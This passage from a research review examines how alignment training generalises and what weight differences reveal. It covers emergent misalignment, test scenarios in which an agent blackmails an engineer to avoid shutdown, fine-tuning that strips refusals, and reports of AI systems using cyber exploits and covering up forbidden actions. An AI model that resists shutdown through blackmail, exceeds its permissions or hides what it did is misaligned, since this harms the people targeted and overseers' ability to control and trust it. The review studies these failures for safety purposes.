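Training a model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer helped less. The model kept more of its safety in several tests, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove that safety. So making alignment deeper within a response does not necessarily make it resistant to later training.

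### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The evidence so far mostly concerns how models behave on the kinds of prompts they were trained to handle. But models fine-tuned on reckless financial, medical or sports advice often become misaligned on unrelated subjects too, as in Africa and Holmes' experiment. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of such training in hidden states. They studied 33 models, including some with emergent misalignment and others that had learned false facts or a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

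δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the hidden state at token j, halfway through the network. They then used the model itself to translate this average into tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance.

The traces were clear enough for GPT-5 to work out what most of the models had been trained on. Given the averages and five test prompts, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without the averages, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

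Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always representing the concept of cake to some degree. They tested this in three models by replacing the part of the hidden state along δⱼ with its value from the original model. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting web text. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces considerably, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data.

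Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace, but it may have changed the hidden states just as much, because averaging preserves only changes that different texts share. Suppose fine-tuning moves the hidden state by a distance of 1 on every text. If all the changes point the same way, their average also has length 1, but if they point in random directions, the average over 10,000 texts has length about 0.01. Chat data covers many subjects, so its effects are more likely to cancel out.

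A readable trace is therefore better evidence that the training data was uniform than that the model's alignment or misalignment is deep. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models, which safety researchers often use as test cases, may be poor substitutes for models that went through ordinary post-training.

### How far alignment training generalises

How widely a model's good behaviour extends across situations probably matters most for safety, and researchers have to test this directly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done so with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

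In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
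| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples that showed only the right action, but much more when the examples also gave the reasons for it. Examples of the AI advising users who faced dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of examples in which the AI itself was tempted, even though they made up less than 1/28 as much data and did not require the AI to act.

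The two best datasets gave the same result on this test but not on others. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice misbehaved least often overall. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

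They do not report how far each dataset moved the weights. Training on 85 million tokens probably moved them further than training on 3 million, in which case the larger update produced the narrower improvement, but learning rates and the content of the data also affect the distance.

In separate experiments, they trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The resulting improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much easier test than the harmful fine-tuning in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiments.

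What a model learns from alignment training can also depend on what it learned before. Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The fine-tuning data and weight update would not be enough to explain the difference without information about the starting model.

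Short training runs can also have fairly broad effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

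Those problems all had public benchmarks, but failures in real use may be harder to anticipate. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now studies what happens inside models, partly to predict how training will affect their alignment. Developers therefore can't assume that alignment training will generalise well, even though it can.

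### What weight geometry can show

If post-training moved a model's weights by 3%, there must be an unaligned model nearby, because moving the weights back by the same amount restores the unaligned base model. The small distance does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning would find that model. A large distance would not protect the alignment from later training, because other unaligned models may be much closer than the base model. For example, the six steps that removed most of Llama 2's refusals probably moved each weight by about 0.0001 at most.

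The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Altaf's random noise was as large as a real post-training update, but it destroyed most of a model's ability in mathematics. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found something similar when they changed the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B in different directions while keeping the overall distortion about the same. Suppressing three features together made the model fill recipes and instructions with placeholder words in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random changes.

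Weight comparisons are more useful for locating where a behaviour could come from. If post-training left the unembedding matrix unchanged, any new refusals must come from other parts of the network. If the matrix did change, restoring the original shows whether the refusals depend on that change. This is why Minixhofer and colleagues' swap of token vectors is informative, while their average cosine of 0.986 could be compatible with either a large effect or none.

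Researchers don't yet know whether they can learn anything from geometry about how broadly a model is aligned. Kutasov and colleagues' models would be good ones to study, because training on temptations and training on advice gave the same score on one test but different results on a broader one. A geometric measure would be useful if it could predict that difference, both in these models and in new pairs. Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers would need to train similar pairs from open models.
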